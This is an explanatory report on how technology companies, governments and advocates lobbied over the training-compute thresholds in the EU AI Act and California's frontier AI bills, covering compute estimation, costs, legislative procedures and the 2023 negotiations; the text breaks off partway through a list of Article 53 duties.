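# Industry lobbying over training-compute thresholds in the EU AI Act and California's frontier AI bills

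## Training compute, the two thresholds and how the two legislatures work

The European Union's AI Act and California's frontier AI bills both use the amount of computation used to train an AI model to decide which developers have extra legal duties. The EU Act, which became law in 2024, sets its threshold at 10^25 arithmetic operations. California's first attempt, Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), set a threshold ten times as high, at 10^26. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in September 2024 and a year later signed a narrower one, SB 53, with the same threshold. Technology companies, investors, national governments and advocacy groups lobbied over both thresholds from 2023 onwards. Some wanted no law for AI models, while others accepted a law but wanted a different threshold. Much of the argument was about technical points, namely what the threshold counts, how much it costs to reach, and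 how well it tracks danger.

### What the thresholds count

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. FLOP counts operations and is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, the unit in which chip makers advertise speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a defence of such thresholds from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed of 312 trillion per second. At that rate, reaching the EU threshold would take about 53,000 chips running for a week, and reaching California's would take about 530,000.

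Nobody counts the operations one at a time. For a language model, engineers estimate them with a formula:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model processes in training. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. To predict the next token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust that parameter afterwards takes about four more operations.

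Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which the company released for download in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta gives the same figure in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The model's training compute is almost four times the EU threshold and a little over a third of California's.

For "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, engineers take N in the formula to be the number of active parameters. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, does this in its comparison of open models. One of them, Trinity Large, has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, and was trained on 17 trillion tokens. The formula therefore gives 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU threshold. Counting all 400 billion parameters would give 4.1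 × 10^25 FLOP and put the model well over the threshold.

Developers can also estimate training compute from their hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds of use, the chips' peak speed and the share of that peak actually achieved. The European Commission (2025), the EU's executive, accepts either method in its guidelines on the rules for general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for large models with many uses. The estimate has to be accurate to within 30%, so a developer could honestly report 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that is actually just above 10^25.

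The Commission wants developers to include in the total, as a general rule, all the computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. That covers the main training run, fine-tuning (later and smaller rounds of training) and the generation of private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count. The Commission excludes safety testing, failed experiments and the compute that went into a "teacher" model whose outputs the new model learns from, a technique called distillation. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, had identified distillation as a way to keep a capable model under the threshold, and wanted regulators to account for a reduction in compute of up to about tenfold. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run, because fine-tuning usually added around 1% to the total when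 they wrote and they thought it impractical to measure again every time somebody adjusts a model.

### What it costs to reach them

Meta's engineers got about 4 × 10^14 operations per second out of each Nvidia H100 chip when they trained Llama on 16,384 of them, roughly 41% of the chip's rated peak. At that speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 69 million chip-hours and, with chips rented at $2 an hour, cost about $139 million. A run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cost a tenth of that, about $14 million. On the same assumptions, training Llama 3.1 405B would cost about $53 million.

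These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. Heim and Koessler put the cost of reaching the two thresholds at $70 million and $7 million, half the figures above, using a rental price of $1.80 an hour, which they call "rather optimistic". Their totals also imply about 7 × 10^14 operations per second from each chip, well above what Meta achieved. Both sets of figures cover only the final training run and leave out salaries and earlier experiments, so the full cost of building such a model is higher. Heim and Koessler also cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles about every two years, so more companies can afford a fixed number of operations over time.

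The tenfold gap between the thresholds matters for any claim about small firms, because a well-funded start-up can raise $14 million for a training run but far fewer can raise $139 million. Most developers are nowhere near either sum. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of models for "sovereign AI", applies the Commission's hardware formula to each training stage and puts the larger model's total at 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a twentieth of the EU threshold.

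### Why lawmakers chose compute

The number 10^26 entered American policy through President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to make companies report on the training of their most powerful models, on how they protected the model weights (the trained parameters) and on the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour (Federal Register, 2023). Until the Secretary set other criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the developer trained it mainly on biological sequence data. Even at the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos knew of no model above 10^26 and of around 20 above 10^25. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and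 Actions*, 2025). By then, state legislators had already used the number as a model for their own legislation.

Compute is attractive as a threshold mostly for practical reasons. Developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts, because they have to book and budget for the chips. A regulator can therefore ask for precautions during training, such as protection against theft of the weights, before there is a finished model to test. More compute requires more money, so a high enough threshold leaves out universities and small companies without a separate test of size. Compute is also harder to game than a benchmark, because a developer could easily tune a model to score badly, whereas training with less compute, other things being equal, produces a weaker model. The European Commission adds that compute combines model size and quantity of data in one number, so regulators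 do not need to set a limit for each.

Compute thresholds rest on "scaling laws", the regular relationships researchers have found between training compute and a model's prediction error. Lower error tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater potential for harm. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that none of these three links is perfect and that compute is therefore a "very crude proxy for risk". They propose using it as a first filter to identify models worth examining, with developers' obligations then depending on the results of the examination. EU law has a precedent in the Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess the systemic risks they create, even though user numbers do not measure harm either.

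The more serious problem is that a model can gain capability outside training. It can often do better if it uses more computation on each answer, for instance by producing many attempts and choosing among them. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives an example in which a capability that would otherwise need 10^26 training operations needs only 10^24 with this extra computation. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that developers can usually cut training compute about a hundredfold by using a hundred to a thousand times more compute when the model runs. Somebody has to pay for that extra computation at every use, but neither the EU threshold nor the American order counted it.

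Heim and Koessler point out that cloud companies could confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model or its data. But according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no existing regime has set up an independent technical way to check compute figures, so regulators depend on what developers tell them.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares compute thresholds with two alternatives, thresholds based on capabilities and on estimated risk. Regulators care about risk itself, but estimates of it are still highly unreliable. Capabilities track risk better than compute does, but they are harder to measure. A federal executive order of June 2026 has since taken the capability approach, telling agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier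 models" (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Developers submit their models for review voluntarily under that order, so a disputed test result matters much less to them than it would under a law with fines.

### Where lobbyists can act

In the EU, the Commission drafts a law and sends it to the European Parliament, whose members are directly elected, and the Council, which is made up of ministers from the national governments. Both can amend the draft. The European Parliament describes the two bodies as equals, and both must approve an identical text before it becomes law. Parliament decides by majority. The Council usually needs 55% of governments, representing 65% of the EU's population, according to EU Monitor's *Ordinary legislative procedure (COD)*. Four governments can block a text if they represent more than 35% of the population.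 A company that fails to persuade Parliament can therefore still succeed by persuading the governments of a few large countries, and its own country's ministers may be easier to reach than the members of a parliamentary committee.

Once Parliament and the Council each have a position, their negotiators meet the Commission in closed sessions called trilogues. The treaties allow up to three readings of a bill. But European Parliament records show that in the 2019–2024 term, which included the AI Act, the two bodies agreed on every bill under this procedure by the early second reading. In practice, negotiators settle the wording in trilogues, and outsiders can influence it only through the participants.

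Lobbying continues after the law passes, because the Commission can still change the compute figures. It can change the 10^25 threshold by a delegated act, a measure that adjusts specified details of a law without reopening the whole text. It also interprets the law through guidelines. It held a month of public consultation on the July 2025 guidelines, and afterwards it raised the level of compute that marks a model as general-purpose to 10^23. It is unclear whether lobbying prompted this change. The Commission's stated reason was that some of the smaller models it had used as reference points came from academic and non-profit groups and were unrepresentative.

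California's procedure is more public and has more stages at which a bill can be stopped. According to LRI History's *How a Bill Becomes Law* (2026), a bill goes to a policy committee, then to a fiscal committee, then to a vote of the full house, and it repeats all three steps in the second house. If the second house amends the bill, the first must agree to the changes. Companies and advocacy groups can send letters of support or opposition through the legislature's online portal. They can also press the author for amendments before each vote, and an author who needs votes has reason to consider their requests.

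Then the bill reaches the governor, who can sign it, veto it or let it become law without a signature. According to the City of Cupertino, the governor normally has 12 days to act, but has 30 at the end of the session, when many bills arrive together. Two-thirds of each house can override a veto, but the California Budget & Policy Center calls overrides "extremely rare". Opponents who have failed in both houses therefore get a last chance to stop the bill by persuading the governor to veto it, and nobody in the EU procedure has a comparable power.

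### Five separate disputes

Heim and Koessler divide the policymaker's task into five questions: which risks to counter, which models pose them, which metric identifies those models, what value of it to use, and what to require above that value. The lobbying in Brussels and Sacramento divides in a similar way, except that exemptions became a fight of their own. The disputes were over:

- whether to regulate models at all, or only their uses in areas such as hiring and medicine;
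- whether compute is the right test, as against capabilities, number of users or some estimate of risk;
- where the number sits;
- who is exempt, in particular small companies and developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download;
- what duties follow, from a simple report to safety testing, security measures and liability for harm.

The right level for a compute threshold depends on the duties it triggers. Heim and Koessler argue that a crude metric should trigger only light duties, and that stricter duties call for a higher threshold. Someone who finds 10^25 FLOP reasonable for notifying the Commission may find it far too low for an obligation to reduce risks.

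A company can also get similar relief from different changes to the law. A developer with an open-weight model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, as Meta had in July 2024, would escape the EU's extra duties if legislators dropped the rules for models, chose a capability test that the model did not meet, raised the threshold to 10^26, or exempted open-weight models. If legislators did none of these things but made the duties lighter, the developer would still be covered, but at little cost. A company can therefore endorse compute as a test and still fight the law hard, and a company that complains about the number may object to any number.

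## The campaign against EU rules for foundation models, June to November 2023

The first draft of the AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021, had no compute threshold and no rules for AI models as such. It regulated AI systems according to their intended use, with strict requirements for software that screens job applicants and almost none for spam filters. A model like GPT-4, on which OpenAI built ChatGPT, doesn't fit this scheme well because it has no single intended use. According to the law firm CMS, the worldwide success of such tools made a law based only on intended use seem insufficient. The European Parliament's draft of 14 June 2023 therefore added rules for "foundation models", large models that developers can adapt to many tasks.

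Parliament's text would have put duties on the developers of all foundation models. Bram Vranken, a campaigner at the Brussels lobby watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory, describes them in Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* as basically a duty of due diligence. Developers would have had to show that they had done everything they could to reduce risks to fundamental rights, check their training data for bias and lower their environmental impact. The text had no compute threshold, so a start-up with fifteen employees would have had the same duties as Google, which gave European start-ups their own reason to oppose it.

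In 2023 the chief executives of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft travelled to Europe to meet commissioners and heads of state, and Google's Sundar Pichai saw three commissioners in one day. Vranken wrote during the year that 86% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI had been with industry. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) later put the share for 2023 at 78%. However, meeting counts are weak evidence of influence. By Vranken's count, companies also accounted for 66% of the AI meetings held by members of the European Parliament that year, yet Parliament voted for the duties.

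At the end of June, about 150 European companies signed an open letter claiming that the Act "would jeopardise Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty". Its initiators included René Obermann, who chairs the board of the aerospace company Airbus; Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, a founding partner of the venture fund La Famiglia; and Cédric O, a former French minister who had just co-founded the AI company Mistral. The letter made it harder to treat opposition to the rules as a purely American interest.

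### Mistral and Cédric O

Mistral was less than seven weeks old when Parliament voted. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told a French parliamentary inquiry under oath that he and two colleagues founded it on 28 April 2023 with about fifteen other people, mostly researchers. The founders had worked for large American companies and wanted to counter an oligopoly they saw forming, according to the transcript, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026).

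A little over two months after Mistral was founded, its representatives met Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission's digital policy department, to discuss generative AI. President Emmanuel Macron also invited Mistral and another French start-up, Dust, to dinner at the Élysée Palace.

O advised Macron and the prime minister on the digital economy from 2017 to 2019, then served as secretary of state for digital affairs until May 2022. In April 2023 he became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral through his consulting company, and he advised it on public affairs until February 2024. The chairman of the inquiry set out this history when O testified, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026). Vranken adds that Mistral opened a lobbying office in Brussels over the summer of 2023 and put O in charge of EU relations.

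France's ethics authority for public officials had restricted what O could do after leaving office. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, it barred him from lobbying his former colleagues in government and from owning shares in technology companies. The group also cites reports that his Mistral shares earned him €23 million. A ban that broad would be hard to reconcile with his stake in Mistral, but the group gives neither its exact terms nor its duration, and it documents no breach. Some of O's contact with the state was also at the government's invitation, because he and Mensch both sat on an advisory committee on generative AI set up by Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne, as did representatives of Meta, Google and Renault.

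Critics also accuse O of changing his views when he changed jobs. As a minister in 2022, he told a conference in New York that "we need more regulation", even if that meant different rules in the EU and the United States. O told the inquiry that his positions had not changed "one iota" and that the provisions he objected to had appeared only in September 2023. That is roughly right for the compute test, which entered the negotiations that autumn, but it does not explain the open letter he helped to initiate in June. The 2022 remark does not prove much, though, because somebody can want more regulation of technology companies in general and still oppose a particular set of rules for AI models.

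Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that Mistral and its German counterpart Aleph Alpha "tipped the scales". Its most direct evidence in the French case is a Twitter post by Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu. He wrote after the Élysée dinner that for the first time in his life he had said something one week and seen the state make an announcement based on it the next. Polu was not speaking for Mistral, and in the words the group quotes he doesn't mention the AI Act or say what the announcement was.

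The idea of regulating only the uses of AI was also older than Mistral. The Commission started from it in 2021, and it was still the approach when EU governments discussed the draft in December 2022. Mistral seems more likely to have hardened the French position than to have created it, because ministers now had a promising national company to protect.

In November 2026 Mensch denied that Mistral was Macron's "personal project" and said that support for AI transcended political boundaries, according to eNCA's *Mistral AI not French president's 'personal project'* (2026). By then the French government held an indirect stake in Mistral. The company's argument from European sovereignty later drew criticism because it had been negotiating a partnership with Microsoft while it lobbied, as Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*.

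### Aleph Alpha and the German government

Jonas Andrulis's company Aleph Alpha, based in Heidelberg, had been developing language models since 2019. Between June and November 2023 it met German ministers and state secretaries 12 times. Corporate Europe Observatory names Chancellor Olaf Scholz, Economy Minister Robert Habeck and Digital Minister Volker Wissing among those it met. In August Andrulis was a guest at the cabinet's retreat in Meseberg, outside Berlin, where he met the entire government.

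Aleph Alpha did its own lobbying, according to its August 2023 entry in the German parliament's lobby register (Bundestag, 2023). The entry lists the AI Act among the laws the company was interested in, and members of the government among its contacts. A later entry, the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025), describes the company's lobbying as one-to-one talks and events, with occasional written statements on specific legislation.

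Ministers had their own reasons to seek the company out, which made it easier for the company to get meetings. In an internal memo of April 2023, officials at the economy ministry (BMWK) recommended "making the BMWK visible" on AI because the subject was getting so much media coverage.

The German campaign group LobbyControl obtained some of Aleph Alpha's lobby papers. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's summary, the company insisted that the law should regulate the applications of AI models, not the models themselves. Corporate Europe Observatory adds that the German government "picked up" this point. The papers are evidence of what the company wanted, but the claim about the government is an inference from the fact that ministers later took the same position, which predated the lobbying in both Germany and France.

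In a December statement, Aleph Alpha (2023) described its position as "a moderate regulatory approach". It said it was worried about legal uncertainty. The Act contained many undefined terms, and the company feared that having to interpret them would hurt smaller providers most. It also warned that rules stricter than those elsewhere would put Europe at a disadvantage.

### Whether to regulate uses or models

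The start-ups' main argument was that the danger of an AI model depends on how people use it. O told the French inquiry, borrowing a comparison from the engineer Luc Julia, that hammers are not regulated but hitting somebody with one is illegal. The same powerful model might help the national weather service study clouds, help a laboratory develop medicines, or run a product for children. O thought strict rules were right for the children's product but saw no reason to regulate the model itself. The inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, objected that a hammer does not decide where to strike.

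The second argument was about cost. Mensch told the inquiry that only fairly solid companies can bear the extra cost of regulation, so rules meant to restrain American firms end up favouring them. He added that new rules set off lobbying over how they apply, which the American companies win because they have far more lobbyists in Brussels.

Mistral's staffing gives some idea of the compliance burden. By May 2026 it had five compliance staff out of about 1,000 employees, or 0.5% of its workforce. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that it had 22 employees in its early period, when five people would have been almost a quarter of the staff. A smaller company might well need fewer, though, and Mensch described the five as part of the cost of many overlapping rules, including those on data protection and copyright. O conceded that regulation by training compute was not a problem for a company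 like Mistral, which had raised a lot of money, but he was concerned about newer and smaller firms.

Researchers and MEPs who defended Parliament's text replied that a law based only on uses gives obligations to companies that cannot meet them. A small firm that builds a recruitment tool on another company's model can test the tool's answers and filter out some of the bad ones, but it cannot inspect the training data, retrain the model or see the results of the developer's own tests. If the model is biased against older applicants, every firm that builds on it has to discover the problem separately, and none can correct it in the model itself.

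I find no sign that the start-ups answered this point directly.

Aleph Alpha accepted part of this reply in October, when it backed requiring developers of closed models to give information to the firms that build on them. The reply also weakens the argument about cost, because taking duties away from a handful of developers leaves more work for the many smaller firms that use their models, and a good number of those firms are European. It is a strong case for making developers test and document their models, but it does less to justify Parliament's other demands, such as the one on environmental impact.

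### Spain's three tiers

Spain held the Council's rotating presidency in the second half of 2023, so it negotiated with Parliament on behalf of the governments. In October it circulated a compromise with three levels of duties:

- Developers of all foundation models would document the model and its training, test it against benchmarks and report the results of internal red-teaming.
- Developers of "very capable" foundation models would have additional duties, including red-teaming by vetted outsiders. Training compute would decide which models belonged here.
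- Certain widely used general-purpose systems would form a third group, which the law would define by their number of registered business or consumer users.

According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), the proposals for the most powerful models also included registration in an EU database, an assessment of systemic risks and audits. On 7 November Spain added an enforcement plan. Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) explains that only the Commission would investigate certain breaches of the foundation-model rules, on its own initiative or after a complaint, and that it could demand access to a model.

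Spain's plan partly met the start-ups' complaint about cost, because the heaviest duties would no longer apply to everyone. But it opened a dispute about how to identify the top group. Besides compute and user numbers, the criteria under discussion included the amount of training data and the number of high-risk applications that used a model. The Council wanted the Commission to set the criteria within 18 months of the Act's entry into force, but Parliament thought the decision important enough to belong in the Act itself. Parliament's two lead negotiators, Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei, circulated a first set of criteria in early November.

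Google opposed both the tiers and the compute test. It argued in a lobbying paper, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), that more compute goes with more capability only if the model's architecture, training algorithm and data stay the same. Developers keep improving all three, so a later model can perform as well with fewer operations. Google pointed to small models with surprisingly good results, including Mistral 7B, and to models that learn from the outputs of larger ones. This is a good argument against leaving a threshold unchanged for years, but one of Google's examples, LoRA, does not support it. The paper presents LoRA as a way to keep performance with fewer operations, but LoRA is a method of fine-tuning an existing model and does not reduce the compute needed for the original training.

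Google also argued that compute cannot measure safety. It gave the example of two models trained with the same compute, one by a developer that checks its data and tests constantly, the other by a developer that does neither. The first model would be much safer. Google was right that compute does not measure safety, but the purpose of the threshold was to decide which developers have to test. In Google's example, a duty to test would change the careless developer's behaviour and add little work for the careful one.

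If there had to be an extra tier, Google wanted performance tests to define it. It compared these to "crash tests for cars", as opposed to checks on how the manufacturer built them. But it acknowledged in the same paper that such tests were "not commonly established or defined", and it wanted voluntary codes to settle the details. It also objected to mandatory testing by outsiders and to a requirement to test products before launch, although car makers must pass crash tests before they can sell a car.

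Aleph Alpha responded to Spain's proposal jointly with two other AI companies, Lengoo and Nyonic, and a European industry association. Their statement, the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), is dated 24 October, the day of the trilogue. The signatories rejected the compute test as inadequate, impractical and easy to circumvent. They wrongly denied any correlation between the number of operations and a model's capabilities, except that the model may be large. Even Google had accepted that there was an association. They also defined FLOPS as operations per second and linked the figure to CPUs, which are general-purpose processors, although developers train large models mostly on GPUs and similar chips.

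Their counter-proposal did not fit the view that only the uses of a model need regulation. It would have required every developer of a foundation model to document its data, risks and test results, carry out internal red-teaming and cooperate with the authorities. Developers that published their model, its risk documentation and a guide to responsible use would have had no further duties. All others would also have needed outside red-teaming before release, independent audits after release, and a system for managing risks, including systemic ones.

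The signatories called this "a possible middle ground". Aleph Alpha may have preferred no rules for models and offered these rules as a fallback, or it may have asked ministers for one thing and the trilogue negotiators for another. Either way, it had publicly accepted binding duties on models by late October.

Industry agreed much more about what was wrong with compute than about what should replace it. Google dismissed user numbers as "a poor signifier" of risk. O told the inquiry in 2026 that he would have had no problem with very strong obligations for companies with enough users to be "structuring" players in the market. The European AI Forum wanted to distinguish open developers from closed ones. A test based on users would have applied to Google well before Mistral, and a test based on openness would have been hardest on companies with closed models. Each proposal was convenient for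 the company or group that made it, though that does not make any of them wrong.

### The French, German and Italian non-paper

The negotiations nearly collapsed in November. A technical meeting broke down over foundation models around the 9th, and the next day the news site Euractiv reported that the whole law was at risk. France, supported by Germany and Italy, had come out against any regulation of foundation models. Blocking a text in the Council takes at least four countries with more than 35% of the EU's population. These three had about 47%, so they needed only one more country, of any size.

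Officials from the three countries had met technology companies in October to discuss industrial cooperation on AI. Afterwards Habeck called for "an innovation-friendly regulation on AI, including general purpose AI". Vranken wrote that Habeck "sounded like a tech spokesperson". But Habeck's statement could have meant light rules for models or none, and it is not evidence of what the companies had asked for.

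Italy, France and Germany set out their position on 18 November in a non-paper, an informal document that EU governments circulate during negotiations. *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) starts from the principle that the Act regulates "the application of AI and not the technology as such". The governments accepted rules for general-purpose AI systems, meaning products built on models, but for the models themselves they opposed "un-tested norms" and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". They also rejected Spain's central idea, writing that they were "opposed to a two-tier approach for foundation models".

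The mandatory part of this self-regulation was the model card, a document in which a developer describes a model's capabilities and limits. The governments suggested that it might include the number of parameters, the intended use, and the results of bias studies and security red-teaming. Training compute was not among their examples. A new AI governance body could help write guidelines and check how developers applied the cards. Companies could report breaches of the code to this body.

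The governments wrote that "no sanctions would be applied initially". Penalties could follow only after an observation period, and only if developers had repeatedly broken the transparency requirements and failed to correct reported breaches. The authorities would also first have to analyse the failures and assess the impact of a sanctions system. A developer could therefore have ignored the code for a considerable time without being penalised.

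The governments said they wanted to avoid unnecessary burdens on companies so that "European players can emerge". An earlier idea was to bind only the major providers, most of them American, but The Decoder reported that the three governments worried this would reduce trust in smaller European ones. A customer might prefer a model whose developer had to follow the code. This is a reasonable argument for applying some rules to everyone, but it does not explain why the largest developers should have no additional duties.

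The non-paper resembled Google's position in several ways, including its emphasis on uses, its support for codes and its opposition to tiers. The governments did not necessarily take these ideas from Google, since the Council had favoured a use-based law long before. Less than four weeks before the non-paper, Aleph Alpha, Germany's leading AI start-up, had publicly accepted compulsory outside testing and independent audits for closed models. The German government was now asking for weaker rules than the company had accepted. Either Aleph Alpha had asked for weaker rules in private, as LobbyControl's papers suggest, or ministers had their own reasons for wanting them.

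Parliament reacted badly to the non-paper. "This is a declaration of war," one of its officials told Euractiv (*France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models*, 2023). On 28 November, a group of AI experts wrote to the German government that people would see a weakened or failed Act as "a historic failure".

The governments were still divided. By 1 December the Commission had proposed a two-tier approach and Spain was pushing for one, while France, Germany and Italy still favoured self-regulation, according to Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (Stanford CRFM, 2023). Parliament still insisted on binding requirements, and only a few days of negotiation remained.

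## How the 10^25 presumption entered the AI Act, December 2023 to March 2024

On 19 November, the day after France, Germany and Italy set out their position, the Commission circulated a compromise. It kept two tiers of duties but relied on codes of practice for models in the upper tier. Taylor Wessing judged that the text weakened the rules overall.

The compromise did not end the deadlock. On 27 November the Spanish presidency told Parliament's negotiators that it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. Parliament would accept a code only alongside binding rules. Under its proposal, developers would have to supply the technical information that other firms needed to comply with the Act. Developers of models that posed systemic risks would also have to test and secure those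 models and follow environmental standards. The meeting ended without progress on foundation models, nine days before the final trilogue.

Unlike Mistral, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized technology firms, wanted requirements on foundation models, according to Stanford CRFM. Its position fits the argument that rules for model developers spare the many smaller firms that build on their models.

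### From 10^26 to 10^25 in eight days

On 28 November Spain sent the other governments a draft with numbers in it, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). It used the term "general-purpose AI model" in place of "foundation model" and set the compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP, the figure President Biden had used in his executive order a month earlier. By 6 December, when the final trilogue opened, the figure was 10^25. The new number appears in a leaked draft of that date, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023). Several other provisions changed in the same eight days:

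| | Draft of 28 November | Draft of 6 December |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute that triggers the presumption | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than 10^25 FLOP |
| At least 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Triggers a second presumption | One factor the Commission considers |
| How the Commission can change the threshold | Implementing act | Delegated act |
| Who must evaluate models using standardised protocols | Developers of all general-purpose models | Developers of models with systemic risk |
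| Adversarial testing (red-teaming) | Documented where applicable | Required for models with systemic risk |
| Upper-tier developers that do not follow a code | May rely on other forms of self-regulation | Need the Commission's approval for an alternative |

The lower figure made the law stricter for the largest developers. But having many business users no longer placed a model in the upper tier automatically. Developers below the threshold also no longer had to evaluate their models using standardised protocols.

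Parliament won the change to delegated acts. The governments preferred implementing acts, which involve them more closely in the decision, but Spain had warned them that it would have to give up some implementing acts to get a deal.

The trilogue lasted 36 hours. Negotiators provisionally agreed on the rules for AI models after 22 hours, then got stuck on police use of AI, according to the Euractiv headlines that accompany Bertuzzi (2024). They reached a deal on the whole Act on 8 December.

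### Where the number came from

The idea of a compute test seems to have come from researchers. Kutterer's *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* credits it to the "Center for AI Governance", apparently the Oxford institute where Heim and Koessler later wrote their defence of such thresholds. Kutterer also cites a prominent July 2023 paper that gave 10^26 FLOP as an example of a simple threshold for dangerous capabilities. Spain brought compute into the negotiations in October, and Google and the European AI Forum argued against it. It is therefore hard to argue that industry lobbied for the test itself.

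According to Kutterer, the thresholds under discussion in the trilogue ranged from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP, a 100,000-fold difference. A threshold of 10^21 would have been a hundredth of the level at which the Commission now treats a model as general-purpose, so the upper tier would have covered many small models.

Neither draft explains the move to 10^25 or identifies who requested it. The December draft marks its changes against an earlier Commission text, which suggests the Commission was closely involved in the drafting. But the request could have come from Parliament, a government or the Commission's own staff.

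At a press conference after the deal, the Commission said it had chosen the criterion to include important generative AI models and that the rules "were not written with certain companies in mind", according to Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act*. That is a reason to set the threshold near the level of the leading models, but it does not explain the exact figure.

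Both drafts define "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. GPT-4 was among the most advanced models in late 2023, but no known model had reached 10^26 FLOP. A presumption at 10^26 would therefore have missed the models that the definition described, and lowering it to 10^25 fixed this. I think this is the most likely reason for the change, though no published document confirms it.

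A wish to protect Mistral and Aleph Alpha may help explain why the threshold did not fall below 10^25. At 10^24, the presumption might soon have covered European developers, which would have given France and Germany more reason to withhold their agreement. The same wish cannot explain why the threshold fell from 10^26, because the higher figure would have protected the two companies even better.

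On 1 December, Stanford CRFM had proposed basing the upper tier on a model's demonstrated impact instead, measured for example by the number of paying customers or the number of applications built on it. The Commission's new AI Office would set the threshold later. Such measures track a model's actual influence more closely than compute does. But a developer only knows these numbers after release, as Google had pointed out about user counts, and that is too late to require testing before release. Stanford CRFM also accepted that some of these numbers are harder to track for open-weight models.

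### How the presumption works

Article 51 of the final EU AI Act, *Classification of General-Purpose AI Models as General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* (2024), places a model in the upper tier if it has high-impact capabilities, as shown by suitable technical tools, indicators and benchmarks. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it, so the Commission does not have to prove that the model is capable or dangerous before the extra duties begin.

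Article 52 requires a company that plans a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP to notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after it crosses the threshold. Under the December draft, the two weeks also begin if the company learns that it will cross the threshold, so it may have to notify the Commission before it has finished the model. The Commission depends on companies for this and told reporters that they were "best placed to make this assessment", according to Techzine.

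The company can try to rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission. *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* required "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that, because of its specific characteristics, the model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks. The company might argue that its model took a lot of compute to train but can only do a narrow range of tasks. If the Commission is not persuaded, the model stays in the upper tier. Kutterer compares this procedure to the one in the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. Under the Digital Services Act, however, a platform must go to court to challenge its designation.

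Article 51 also lets the Commission place a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP in the upper tier if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria in Annex XIII include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the types of input and output (such as text or images), evaluations of capabilities, the number of users and access to tools. The test of 10,000 business users was kept in the annex as a sign that a model has a wide reach.

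The Commission's power to designate models partly addresses Google's complaint that a compute threshold would miss small but dangerous models. However, the Commission must designate each model individually, whereas the presumption applies automatically, so a capable model below the threshold could be on the market for some time before the extra duties apply to it.

The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act. The December draft only allowed it to do so, while the final text requires it to "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". The final text mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change, but does not specify whether the threshold should go up or down. Heim and Koessler explain that better algorithms are a reason to lower it, while cheaper compute, which brings smaller companies above the threshold, is a reason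 to raise it. According to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026), the Commission had still not committed to an update in April 2026.

### The duties in the two tiers

Article 53 applies to developers of general-purpose models at any level of compute, with exceptions for some open models. They have four main duties:

- keep technical documentation of the model, including how they trained and tested it, for the authorities;
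- give firms that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
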